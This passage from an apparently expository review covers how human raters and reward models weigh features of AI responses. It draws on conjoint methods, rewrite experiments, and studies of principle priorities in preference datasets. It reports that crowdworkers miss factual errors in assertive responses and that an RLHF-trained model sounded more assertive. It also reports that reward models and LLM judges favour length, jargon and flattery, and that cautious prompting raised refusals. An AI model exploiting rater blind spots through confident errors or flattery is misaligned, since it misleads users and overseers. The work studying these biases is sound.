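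This is enough to estimate the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For income, the AMCE is how much more likely a candidate is to beat an opponent when rich than when poor, with everything else the same, averaged over every combination of the other attributes. Each combination is weighted by how often it occurs. When researchers draw every attribute independently, the estimate is the share of rich candidates who won minus the share of poor ones who did. The two-by-two example is the smallest case, with ratings in place of choices.

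The AMCE requires neither the Bradley-Terry model nor a weighted sum. It is valid even if people choose by vetoes, although the average alone won't reveal them. To detect vetoes, the analyst needs interactions, which compare the AMCE of one attribute at different values of another. The AMCE also averages over people, so raters with opposite preferences can cancel out. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2023) defends the AMCE as a meaningful way to aggregate individual preferences. That defence applies if the analyst wants to know what a pool of raters will reward, but not if the analyst wants to know what a typical rater cares about.

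Hainmueller and colleagues also assume that earlier pairs don't affect later choices and that it doesn't matter which option appears first. Both assumptions could fail with AI responses. A rater who catches a false claim in the third pair may read the fourth more suspiciously. Researchers can check the first assumption by comparing people's first choices with their later ones, and the second by estimating the effects separately for each position on the screen.

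Some combinations of attributes make no sense. In a second experiment, on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues required profiles of doctors and research scientists to include at least two years of college. Similarly, a response can't both refuse a request and fulfil it in detail. Effects that depend on such a combination can't be estimated without further assumptions.

The method is harder to apply to AI responses. A conjoint experiment usually presents candidates as a table of attributes, so participants know each candidate's income, but raters reading a response have to notice a false sentence themselves. A table listing "one factual error" would measure how much raters mind an error they know about, while their judgments of real text also depend on whether they find it. Running both versions with the same raters would help separate these two effects.

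*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) found that language models used as participants in conjoint experiments matched how often people chose each attribute fairly accurately, but did not consistently match the combinations people chose or their individual decisions. For example, a model might reproduce the average preference for skilled immigrants but not how people trade skill off against country of origin. Studies of how raters balance competing criteria depend on these trade-offs, so language models may not be a reliable source of the many choices that conjoint experiments need.

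### Confident errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran a regression and an experiment that changes what the regression seems to mean. The error rates are now of historical interest because the models date from 2023.

For the regression, the team collected 900 texts from four models and human writers. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they considered important. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error: harmful content, poor fluency, exceeding a chatbot's scope, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, bad formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the prompt, and self-contradiction.

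The team then fitted a Lasso regression, which penalises large weights and sets the weakest ones to zero. Six of the ten error types had nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had much smaller ones. These weights seem to show that people mind not getting an answer far more than getting a false one.

The four zero weights, which seem to include those for harmfulness and poor fluency, mean very little because those errors were so rare. If an error is unrelated to the others, a standard Lasso with the team's penalty of 0.01 reduces its weight by about 0.01 / (p(1 − p)), where *p* is the share of texts that contain it. Harmful content appeared in about 0.3% of texts, so it would have had to lower the score by more than three points on a scale that spans four to receive any weight. For factual errors, which appeared in about 6% of texts,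 the reduction is only about 0.2 points.

Crowdworkers also labelled some attributes more reliably than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, and noise in an attribute's labels usually lowers its estimated weight. Their general impression of an answer also affected the error labels. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed them an answer to a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factual, even though relevance doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

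The team generated 1,500 responses, most of them with a hidden instruction called a preamble. One preamble asked for a cautious, uncertain answer, as if the model didn't know the topic, another asked for an authoritative and persuasive one, and two more asked for simple or complex language. A separate group of crowdworkers confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. The preambles might also have changed how many errors the responses actually contained, so the researchers acted as experts and checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

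| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the most factual errors in the cautious responses, where the experts found the fewest. They marked the fewest in the assertive responses, although the experts found errors in a quarter of them. The crowdworkers' rate was 57% of the experts' rate for cautious responses but only 9% of it for assertive ones. For inconsistency with the prompt, the figures were 58% and 13%. Complexity made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

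The experts' percentages appear to rest on only 50 to 60 responses each, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The experts also knew the hypothesis. In addition, the cautious preamble raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. With refusals left out, the cautious responses cover only the prompts that the models still attempted, and those responses tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The main conclusions held when the team included the refusals. Even with these limitations, the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive responses.

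Perceived assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, and cautious responses received the lowest ratings. The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since a good answer may simply sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 Chat, the one model in the experiment known to have gone through full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. They call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in many other ways.

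### Indifference or failure to detect

Since raters can't penalise errors they miss, the average penalty for an error is roughly the chance that raters notice it multiplied by the penalty when they do. Suppose the penalty for a noticed error is always one point and raters notice errors at the rates suggested above, 57% in cautious responses and 9% in assertive ones. The average penalty is then 0.57 points in a cautious response and 0.09 in an assertive one, even though the raters care equally about accuracy in both cases. Raters who noticed every error but barely minded those in assertive responses could produce the same averages.

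The invented two-by-two ratings have the same ambiguity. Errors lowered ratings by 0.6 points in hedged answers and 0.4 in assertive ones. Raters may have noticed 60% and 40% of the errors respectively, or they may have noticed them all and been more forgiving of assertive answers. Randomising accuracy and tone shows that both affect the ratings, but not how they do so.

A low weight on factual errors in the Lasso regression could likewise mean that raters didn't care about the errors or that they didn't notice them. Not noticing probably explains a good part of it. The people marking errors had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the people giving overall scores had instructions only to imagine that they had sent the prompt, so they would rarely have lowered a score for an error that takes a search to find.

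The two explanations call for different remedies. Raters who miss errors need more time, better tools or more expertise, but these won't help much if the raters don't care about errors.

Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of the raters about the error and giving them a source. If those raters penalise the error much more than the other half, the other half had been missing it. Researchers could also ask raters whether they noticed anything wrong, but only after they have chosen, because looking for errors first may change their judgement. When Hosking and colleagues had people check for errors before giving an overall score, the scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error. Reasons given after a choice can also help. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) had people in urban India choose between chatbots'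 advice on three diseases and analysed their explanations along with their choices.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes fairly close to the direct test. People accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong turns when it expressed no doubt. When the researchers added a hedge to exactly those turns, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of the correct, unhedged turns barely changed. This might suggest people already cared about the errors but needed a warning.

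A second version of the experiment makes that conclusion less secure. In this version, the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty determined which turns were hedged, and 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Acceptance of those correct turns dropped from 87% to 49%. People seem to have reacted to the hedges at least as much as to actual errors. A preference for assertive answers need not be only about style, because readers may reasonably take a hedge as information about whether an answer is right, even when the model's hedging doesn't reliably track correctness.

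### Undoing the side effects of a rewrite

Rewriting a response keeps more of it fixed than generating a new one does, but the model usually changes more than the prompt asked for. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written scientific texts with versions that a model had improved. Readers tended to prefer the improved versions, especially for clarity and excitement, but also slightly for authenticity, which the prompts hadn't mentioned. So if researchers compared original texts with versions rewritten to sound warmer, some of the apparent preference for warmth could be a preference for the model's general polish.

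*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of length, the analyst has a model shorten a long response and then lengthen the shortened version. The analyst then compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Because the model wrote both, its habitual changes should appear in each and cancel out.

They tested the method on a case with a known answer. A film review shouldn't gain or lose much reward for beginning with a vowel. The team added typing errors only to reviews that began with one, then had GPT-4o change just the opening. It corrected the typing errors too, without being asked. One review received these scores from a reward model:

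| Version | Begins with a vowel | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The vowel seems to lower the score by two points if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer, zero. Across the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the team added more typing errors, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

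When the team applied the method to widely used reward models, they found much smaller effects of length than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. Some of what researchers have called length bias may therefore come from comparing responses that also differed in other ways.

Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average under two conditions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the attribute under study. Correcting typing errors probably satisfies both. The conditions are more doubtful when the rewrite changes length, because the model may add facts when lengthening a response and delete them when shortening one, and those changes wouldn't cancel.

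The second condition could fail for assertiveness in particular. Suppose rewriting introduces a factual error into both versions. If confident prose makes raters less likely to notice errors, as in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, they will penalize the assertive version less for the error than the cautious one, and the method's estimate of the effect of tone will include that difference. Reber and colleagues tested their method on reward models and a sentiment classifier, so their experiments don't show how well it works with people.

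### How people and reward models judge the same rewrites

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to compare human raters with reward models. GPT-4o produced 100 pairs of responses for each of five traits: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the majority judgment was used. Crowdworkers judged four of the traits, but the researchers judged vagueness themselves, so the vagueness results don't show what ordinary raters think.

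People chose the longer version 34% of the time and the version with more jargon 21% of the time. The reward models chose them 60% and 48% of the time. With 89 and 91 usable pairs, the human figures could be off by about ten points for length and eight for jargon, which is too little to close either gap. People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, and the models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time. (The paper prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be. This is probably a misprint, since otherwise both versions would have kept their lists.)

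People clearly disliked jargon in the controlled pairs, but it looks slightly attractive in the reward models' training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from that data and found that when only one response contained jargon, raters had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. A likely reason for the difference is that jargon in ordinary responses often accompanies expertise, while the rewriting adds jargon without the expertise. Length shows a similar reversal, since longer answers do better in Chatbot Arena's regressions.

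The rewrites also exaggerate the trait they are meant to change. The raters were judging answers to everyday questions, but the prompt asked for advanced terminology suited to a technical audience. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Most people would reject that, but they might not mind a technical term or two. In the example for length, the longer answer adds advice to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day and a remark about cortisol, so it contains more facts and jargon as well as more words.

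The results for sycophancy are harder to interpret. Raters chose the flattering version about half the time, but they hardly agreed with each other. The paper's agreement score gives a pair 1 if all three raters agree and two thirds if they split two to one, so three people flipping coins would average 75%. The scores were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. They could fall below 75% because raters could also declare a tie. The even split on flattery could therefore mean that most raters had no clear preference.

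This noise also affects the finding that reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Even a perfect model would disagree half the time with a majority that formed by chance. The gap is more convincing for vagueness, where agreement was 85.7%, although only the researchers judged those pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering response 75% to 85% of the time, much more often than people did.

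The team then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which a response with the exaggerated trait always lost. The average gap between models and people in how often they chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. For list structure, where the models had already matched people, the retraining seems to have overcorrected. Disagreement with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although the change was within the margin of error.

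### Realism and reach

A manipulation check tests whether people noticed the intended change. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), which studied chatbots that use African American English or queer slang, used a strict one. Participants passed only if they answered "Definitely" after talking to the chatbot with the dialect and "Not at all" after talking to the standard one. This confirms that the change was noticeable but doesn't rule out other differences between the chatbots' responses. Hosking and colleagues measured both simplicity of language and assertiveness and found that the two changed together, with responses in simple language also sounding less assertive.

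Reading a few pairs can reveal problems that no check covers. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had seven language models score hedged and confident answers to job interview questions, and the confident ones scored 0.41 to 1.30 points higher. In one pair, both candidates claim to be good at solving problems. The hedged candidate says they enjoy breaking down complex issues, while the confident one says they break problems into smaller parts and apply efficient algorithms. The confident answer is also more specific, and a human interviewer might prefer it for that reason.

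Excluding participants can also undo some of an experiment's planned balance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on warm chatbots, aimed for half of the chatbot's initial answers to be correct. Filtering out some participants shifted that split, so the researchers had to control for correctness in the analysis. They also let the results vary by question, because people found some questions far harder than others.

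The choice of prompts limits how far the results apply. Bharadwaj and colleagues used single English questions with no follow-up, which gave raters less time to warm to flattery or tire of it. Hosking and colleagues' tasks were unlikely to elicit harmful responses, so we can't use them to infer how raters weigh safety against helpfulness. Drawing prompts at random from real conversations would help, as would reporting how much each effect varies between prompts.

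Raters may not respond to a change in proportion to its size, and an experiment that compares a plain answer with a heavily padded one measures only a single effect. In Hosking and colleagues' data, scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive. Another hundred words might therefore raise the score of a short answer but lower that of a long one, and an experiment would need to test several lengths to find where the effect reverses.

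## Comparing raters' choices with written principles

Controlled changes show which attributes sway raters, but not whether raters are doing what the developer asked. A rater who prefers a full answer with an error may be ignoring the guidelines or following them. We need to know what was in the guidelines to tell which.

### What developers asked of raters

Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the data that trained the reward model. For the later evaluation of the finished models, they reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They did not use the second order in training because it would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and the model might then have refused innocuous ones too. A large implicit weight on helpfulness would therefore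 show that the contractors were following their instructions if it appeared in the training labels, but going against them if it appeared in the evaluation labels.

The evaluation instructions also cover trade-offs. Raters should usually favour the more truthful and harmless output. They should favour the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and doesn't concern a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they should ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

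No single set of weights can represent these instructions. For everyday tasks, they resemble a weighted sum in which truthfulness has more weight than helpfulness, but for high-stakes tasks they resemble a veto, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for a falsehood. An analyst who pooled the two kinds of task would get weights that fit neither, even if every rater had followed the instructions perfectly.

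On the Moon pair, the training priorities probably favour A, which gives the full explanation but makes a false claim about sunlight. The evaluation rules are less clear. Astronomy isn't a high-stakes matter, so the verdict depends on whether A is "much" more helpful and whether one false sentence makes it only "slightly" less truthful, and two careful raters could disagree about that. The instructions count overly long or rambling answers as unhelpful, so preferring length for its own sake goes against them, but preferring explanations doesn't.

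The contractors learned their priorities from more than the written instructions. The team hired people partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings, answered questions in a shared chat room and revised the instructions during the project. Even so, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers much less direction and mostly let them define the criteria. They did tell the workers that lying isn't helpful and to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest. They didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The team selected workers mainly for the quality of their writing, and later found that the workers agreed with Anthropic researchers about 63% of the time.

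PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University, labels helpfulness and safety separately. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025), one label marks the more helpful response, judged only on quality, clarity and relevance, and another marks the safer response. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 19 categories of harm, and a safe response always ranks above an unsafe one on the safety label. Another version of the dataset has a single general label that reflects both helpfulness and safety.

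### Turning principles into weights

Neither PKU-SafeRLHF nor Anthropic's hh-rlhf comes with a complete list of the principles behind its labels, so Buyl and colleagues borrowed 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project in which the public helped draw up principles for an AI system. The 21 include "be helpful", "avoid harm", "reject conspiracy theories" and "protect free speech". None is a general requirement to be accurate. The closest is that an AI should provide information only when it is very confident that it is valid.

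GPT-4o reads each preference pair once for every principle and picks the response that adheres to it better, or neither. The team presented the responses in both orders and discarded the few cases in which the order changed the verdict. Each pair then belongs to one of three groups:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a response, and no principle favours the other response.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each response.
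- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

In consensus pairs, all the principles that favour a response favour the same one. Buyl and colleagues call the rate at which raters pick the other response "discretion arbitrariness". In conflict pairs, principles favour different responses. The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of their conflicts in which the rater picks the response that the first principle favours.

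Suppose "avoid harm" and "be helpful" favour different responses in 40 pairs, and raters side with "avoid harm" in 30 of them. The supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 30 / 40 = 0.75. To turn supremacies into priority weights, the method uses the Bradley-Terry formula with principles in place of responses:

P(rater sides with principle 1 over principle 2) = σ(w₁ − w₂)

A probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, so these 40 pairs imply a weight difference of ln 3, or about 1.1. With only 40 pairs, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8.

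Each principle gets one weight, which has to fit its conflicts with all the others. If "avoid harm" is 1.1 above "be helpful" and "be helpful" is 1.1 above "protect free speech", the model predicts that "avoid harm" beats "protect free speech" 90% of the time. If it wins only 60% of those conflicts, no set of weights can fit all three win rates. The method then chooses the weights that fit best overall, giving more influence to pairs of principles that conflict often.

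These priority weights differ from the regression weights in earlier sections because they come from contests between two principles at a time, leaving out all the others. In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user wants to find a rich man on a dating site and use him for his money. The preferred reply says that some people do meet partners online but that the user's approach doesn't sound healthy or compassionate. The rejected reply suggests that the user might be happier spending their time on something else. GPT-4o judged that five principles favoured the preferred reply, including "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech", and that two favoured the rejected one. Each of the five beats each of the two, so this one label produces 10 wins, two of them for free speech, although free speech seems unlikely to have influenced the rater.

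A principle that raters don't care about can get a high priority if it often favours the same response as one they do care about. A joint regression on all the verdicts would reduce this problem.

### How raters, reward models and model judges compare

The principles conflicted in about 15 to 20% of pairs. On hh-rlhf, where Buyl and colleagues used only the harmlessness data, the principles with the highest priority were "reject conspiracy theories", "avoid racism and sexism" and "reject cruelty". "Be helpful", "be obedient" and "protect free speech" were among the lowest. No principle won or lost all its conflicts.

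This ranking is some evidence that the method works. The crowdworkers were picking the more harmful response, so principles about harm should rank above helpfulness. For the same reason, the low priority of "be helpful" doesn't show that they cared little about being helped.

Buyl and colleagues also compared reward models and model judges with the human raters. The discrepancy in the table is the share of pairs of principles that a model and the human raters rank in opposite orders. It is 0% for identical rankings and averages 50% for unrelated ones. Its standard errors range from 2.7 to 6.5 percentage points.

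| | Against consensus, hh-rlhf | Against consensus, PKU | Discrepancy, hh-rlhf | Discrepancy, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
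| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The team trained the Llama-3 and Mistral reward models on each dataset's own labels, and these models' rankings were fairly close to the raters'. The most downloaded reward models, which had also learned from other data, had rankings further from the raters'. On hh-rlhf, the three model judges' rankings were further still, though the differences between GPT-4o, Claude and the most downloaded reward model are within the margin of error. DeepSeek's ranking there was no closer to the raters' than a random ranking would be. However, the hh-rlhf labels reflect an unusual task, and the prompt asked the model judges only which response was better.

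PKU has separate labels for helpfulness and safety, which should help show how raters balance the two when they give one overall verdict. The principle ranking from the general label had a discrepancy of 25.6% with the ranking from the helpfulness label and 32.1% with the one from the safety label. Buyl and colleagues infer that raters prioritised helpfulness when giving the general label, and suggest that this could explain why DeepSeek matched that label so well.

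The difference is too uncertain to support that inference. With 21 principles there are 210 pairs to rank, so a difference of 6.5 percentage points is about 14 pairs. The two discrepancies have standard errors of 4.3 and 3.9 points. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(4.3² + 3.9²) = 5.8 points, and a 95% interval runs from about −5 to +18. Both discrepancies involve the same general label, so their errors may be positively correlated, which would narrow the interval. But the interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were at least about 0.7.

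The consensus pairs suggest the opposite. The general label went against the consensus 14.4% of the time, close to the safety label's 14.0% and well below the helpfulness label's 20.0%. This doesn't show that safety came first, because the general and safety labels may have gone against the consensus on different pairs, and most of the 21 principles concern harm or fairness. Still, PKU's general label isn't reliably closer to helpfulness than to safety.

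### Why raters go against a consensus

Buyl and colleagues describe the raters' disagreement with consensus as arbitrary and compare current alignment practice to a kangaroo court. The figures don't justify such harsh criticism, mainly because the raters never saw the 21 principles.

One principle is enough to form a consensus. If "be helpful" favours one response and the other 20 principles favour neither, that pair counts as a consensus. An hh-rlhf crowdworker who marked the more helpful response as more harmful would then go against the consensus while following Anthropic's instructions. PKU's helpfulness label is supposed to ignore safety, so some of its 20.0% must also come from people applying the instructions correctly.

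Mistakes probably account for a good part of the rest. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers miss it equally often and independently. If they agree only 63% of the time, each group must be wrong on about 24.5% of pairs (2 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.37, the rate of disagreement). Even if the principles' consensus were always judged correctly, crowdworkers would then disagree with it about a quarter of the time, not far below the observed 28.9%. This calculation probably overstates the role of mistakes, because pairs on which the principles agree should be easier than average.

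The reward models provide better evidence. On hh-rlhf, the two that the team trained on the raters' labels went against the consensus 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 28.9% for the raters themselves. Training on thousands of labels tends to average out random mistakes, so some of the raters' disagreement with the consensus was probably noise. The disagreement that remains in the reward models looks more systematic. Raters could consistently value something that the principles omit, or GPT-4o could consistently misread something.

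GPT-4o's errors matter because the method treats its verdicts as correct. Suppose it gets the direction of the consensus wrong in 10% of cases, unrelated to the raters' own choices. If *a* is the share of cases in which raters go against the true consensus, the measured share is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a).

Setting this equal to 28.9% gives *a* = 24% for hh-rlhf, and setting it equal to 14.4% gives *a* = 5.5% for PKU. With an error rate of 20%, *a* for hh-rlhf falls to 15%. Errors of this size are plausible because language models often disagreed about the same principle in Clifford and colleagues' test.

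GPT-4o was also one of the model judges under test. It went against the consensus less than 1% of the time because, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, it was largely agreeing with itself. Claude and DeepSeek did so 7% to 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement attributed to human raters may therefore appear with any judge other than GPT-4o. The comparison also favours the models because they could decline to choose when neither response was clearly better, and the analysis left those pairs out. In the human raters' labels, every pair has a winner.

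### Intended and unintended features in a reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) compared hh-rlhf with criteria closer to the ones its raters used. They divided response features into two "target" features that training was meant to reward, helpfulness and harmlessness, and 17 "spoiler" features that it might reward by accident, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo marked whether each response had each feature.

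Their regression explains a reward model's scores instead of the raters' choices:

score = constant for the pair + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each *f* is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Each *β*, which the team calls a feature imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same. Each pair has its own constant (a fixed effect), so the estimates come from differences within pairs.

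The team ran this regression on two versions of an open-source reward model, one trained on three other preference datasets and one trained on those plus hh-rlhf. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. If the scores are treated as Bradley-Terry scores, a harmless response would beat an otherwise similar harmful one 30% of the time under the first model and 89% under the second. This is reasonable evidence that hh-rlhf's labels taught the model to reward harmlessness, one of the criteria Anthropic had asked its workers to judge.

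Style still affected the reward model's choices after this training. Revel and colleagues had a small language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. On pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels hadn't changed, the reward model agreed with the raters 71% of the time, compared with 74% on the original dataset. Among the features they tested, only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect, and each raised the odds of a new disagreement by only about 10%.

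In 26% of pairs, the second reward model gave the higher score to the response that raters had rejected, which the team calls "alignment resistance". (The abstract links this figure to pairs on which a language model disagreed with the raters, but in the results section it is a share of the whole dataset.) The labels are so noisy that even a model that had learned the raters' underlying preferences perfectly would disagree with many of them. The disagreements therefore don't necessarily mean, as "resistance" suggests, that the labels were right and the model failed to learn from them. Revel and colleagues conclude that noise is partly responsible, and when they read pairs by hand, they often couldn't tell the two responses apart.

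They also derived preferences from GPT-4 Turbo's yes-or-no marks for helpfulness and harmlessness. The marks produced no preference on 73% of pairs, partly because two helpful and harmless answers tie even if one is far better. When the marks did produce a preference, it matched the raters' choice on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with the raters, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with the raters. The team took this as a sign that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo assess helpfulness and harmlessness similarly, and sometimes differently from the raters.

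Part of this disagreement may have a simpler explanation, which is that the team's rule differed from the crowdworkers' task. When one response was helpful but harmful and the other was harmless but unhelpful, the team's rule was always to choose the helpful one, while the task given to the crowdworkers who provided the harmlessness labels favoured the harmless one. The rule therefore builds in disagreement on exactly the pairs that would show how raters balance the two criteria.

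The marks for spoiler features are also less reliable than those for the targets. When two smaller language models repeated the marking on 1% of the data, they largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness and somewhat less about helpfulness. For eloquence and sentiment, some of the models' marks were uncorrelated. The fall in the imprint of eloquence could therefore be quite different if another model did the marking.

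### Principles need interpretation

Besides making occasional errors, a model that applies principles has to interpret them. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a principle rarely determines how it should be applied. Someone has to decide which facts of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how to weigh it against others. Adding rules doesn't remove this step, because people have to interpret the new rules too. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' evaluation instructions resolve the conflict between helpfulness and truthfulness with the words "much" and "slightly", which raters have to interpret.

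Buyl and colleagues call choices against a consensus arbitrary, while Razeghi would say that the raters misread or ignored the text of the principles. Neither description fits people who never had the text. The argument applies better to raters who are given written principles and have to use them.

It also shows that the priority weights are ambiguous. A rater who seems to give "avoid harm" a low priority may care little about harm or may define it differently from GPT-4o. In another hh-rlhf conversation, a user with no work experience wants to invent some to get a job as a lawyer. The rejected reply offers to help fix the résumé, and the preferred one asks whether the user has actually done what they claim. GPT-4o judged that "be helpful" favoured the offer, "avoid professional advice" favoured the question, and "avoid harm" favoured neither. A rater could reasonably prefer the question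 because a fraudulent lawyer would harm clients, but the method would attribute that preference to "avoid professional advice".

Asking raters to judge each criterion as well as make an overall choice would help separate how they interpret a criterion from how much weight they give it. If a rater says that response A is safer and then chooses B, the choice can't be due to a different definition of safety.

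Razeghi also points out that judging fixed pairs of responses doesn't show what a model would write itself. This matters for one of Buyl and colleagues' more worrying results, that assistants trained with their reward models still had priorities far from the raters'. On hh-rlhf, the discrepancy for Llama-3 was 69.0% before this training and 71.2% after it. But Buyl and colleagues measured it by asking the assistants to choose between existing responses, whereas the training rewards the responses an assistant writes. The assistants could have learned to write what raters prefer without becoming better judges of other models' responses.

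### What a test against issued guidelines would need

A proper test would compare raters' choices with the exact instructions they had at the time. The instructions must rank the criteria clearly enough for a choice to violate them. The test would also need many pairs in which the criteria conflict. People would have to judge how much the responses differ on each criterion, because rules like Ouyang and colleagues' depend on the size of the difference. Some of these judgments should come from people who don't make the overall choice, since judging the criteria first can change that choice. Some raters should also judge the same pairs twice, to show how often they make mistakes.

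Suppose the instructions say that truthfulness always comes first in medical advice, and repeated ratings suggest that raters pick the response they didn't intend 10% of the time. Raters who always meant to follow the rule would then choose the more truthful response in 90% of the cases where truthfulness conflicts with another criterion. If they choose it in 75%, they meant to follow the rule in about 81% of cases, because 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.1 is about 0.75. Without the repeated ratings, an analyst would conclude that raters chose to break the rule 25% of the time, rather than about 19%.

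Neither hh-rlhf nor PKU-SafeRLHF allows the full test. Anthropic's crowdworkers could define the criteria so freely that their choices could hardly break the instructions. The main exception is the instruction to reward only honest responses. Researchers could check whether the crowdworkers followed it by having experts mark false claims in the helpfulness data.

PKU-SafeRLHF comes closer to allowing this comparison because it has human labels for helpfulness and safety. If its general label covers some of the same pairs, researchers could take the pairs where the helpfulness and safety labels disagree and count how often the general label agrees with each. That would measure the balance between two criteria that people had judged, without GPT-4o. Researchers would also need the instructions for the general label to tell whether raters struck the intended balance. Buyl and colleagues say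 only that this label is based on overall safety and helpfulness, and they give no order of priority.

Ouyang and colleagues collected much of what the test requires. Their contractors gave each output an overall score and marked whether it made up facts, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the user's instruction, and the paper includes the trade-off rules for the final evaluations. OpenAI could check whether outputs with made-up facts scored lower than accurate but less helpful ones, and whether this happened more often in high-stakes tasks. The yes-or-no marks don't distinguish slight falsehoods from serious ones. The test would therefore work best for high-stakes tasks, where the rules make no exception for slight falsehoods.

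## Changing the rating instructions and measuring the weights

To find out whether instructions determine the weights, researchers can randomly assign raters to different instructions, have them judge the same responses, and estimate the weights under each version. Even a perfect match between raters' choices and their guidelines would not settle this, because raters whose guidelines put truthfulness first might have favoured truthful answers anyway.

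Let *I* be 1 for raters told to disregard length and 0 for raters told nothing about it:

P(A preferred) = σ((w₁ + c₁I)d₁ + (w₂ + c₂I)d₂)

Attribute 1 is accuracy and attribute 2 is length. Each *w* is an attribute's weight without the instruction, and each *c* is the change in that weight that the instruction causes. Suppose the instruction leaves the accuracy weight at 1.2 and lowers the length weight from 0.6 to 0.1. Then c₂ is −0.5, and the extra length that makes up for one error rises from 60 words to 360.

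This is the most direct test available. Both groups read the same responses, so any difference in their choices beyond chance comes from the instruction, even if the analyst failed to measure something that matters to raters. Working out which weight changed is harder. In the earlier example of raters who cared only about accuracy, a noisy measure of accuracy produced weights of 0.39 on accuracy and 0.37 on length. If an instruction doubled those raters' concern for accuracy, the estimates would become 0.78 and 0.73, and the instruction would seem to have made them care more about length too.

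### People choosing between paths in a game

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran experiments of this kind with a simple game. A van moves across a grid, losing a point or two on most moves. It gains a point for each coin it picks up and 50 for reaching its destination, and it loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Participants learned the scoring, then chose between pairs of short paths.

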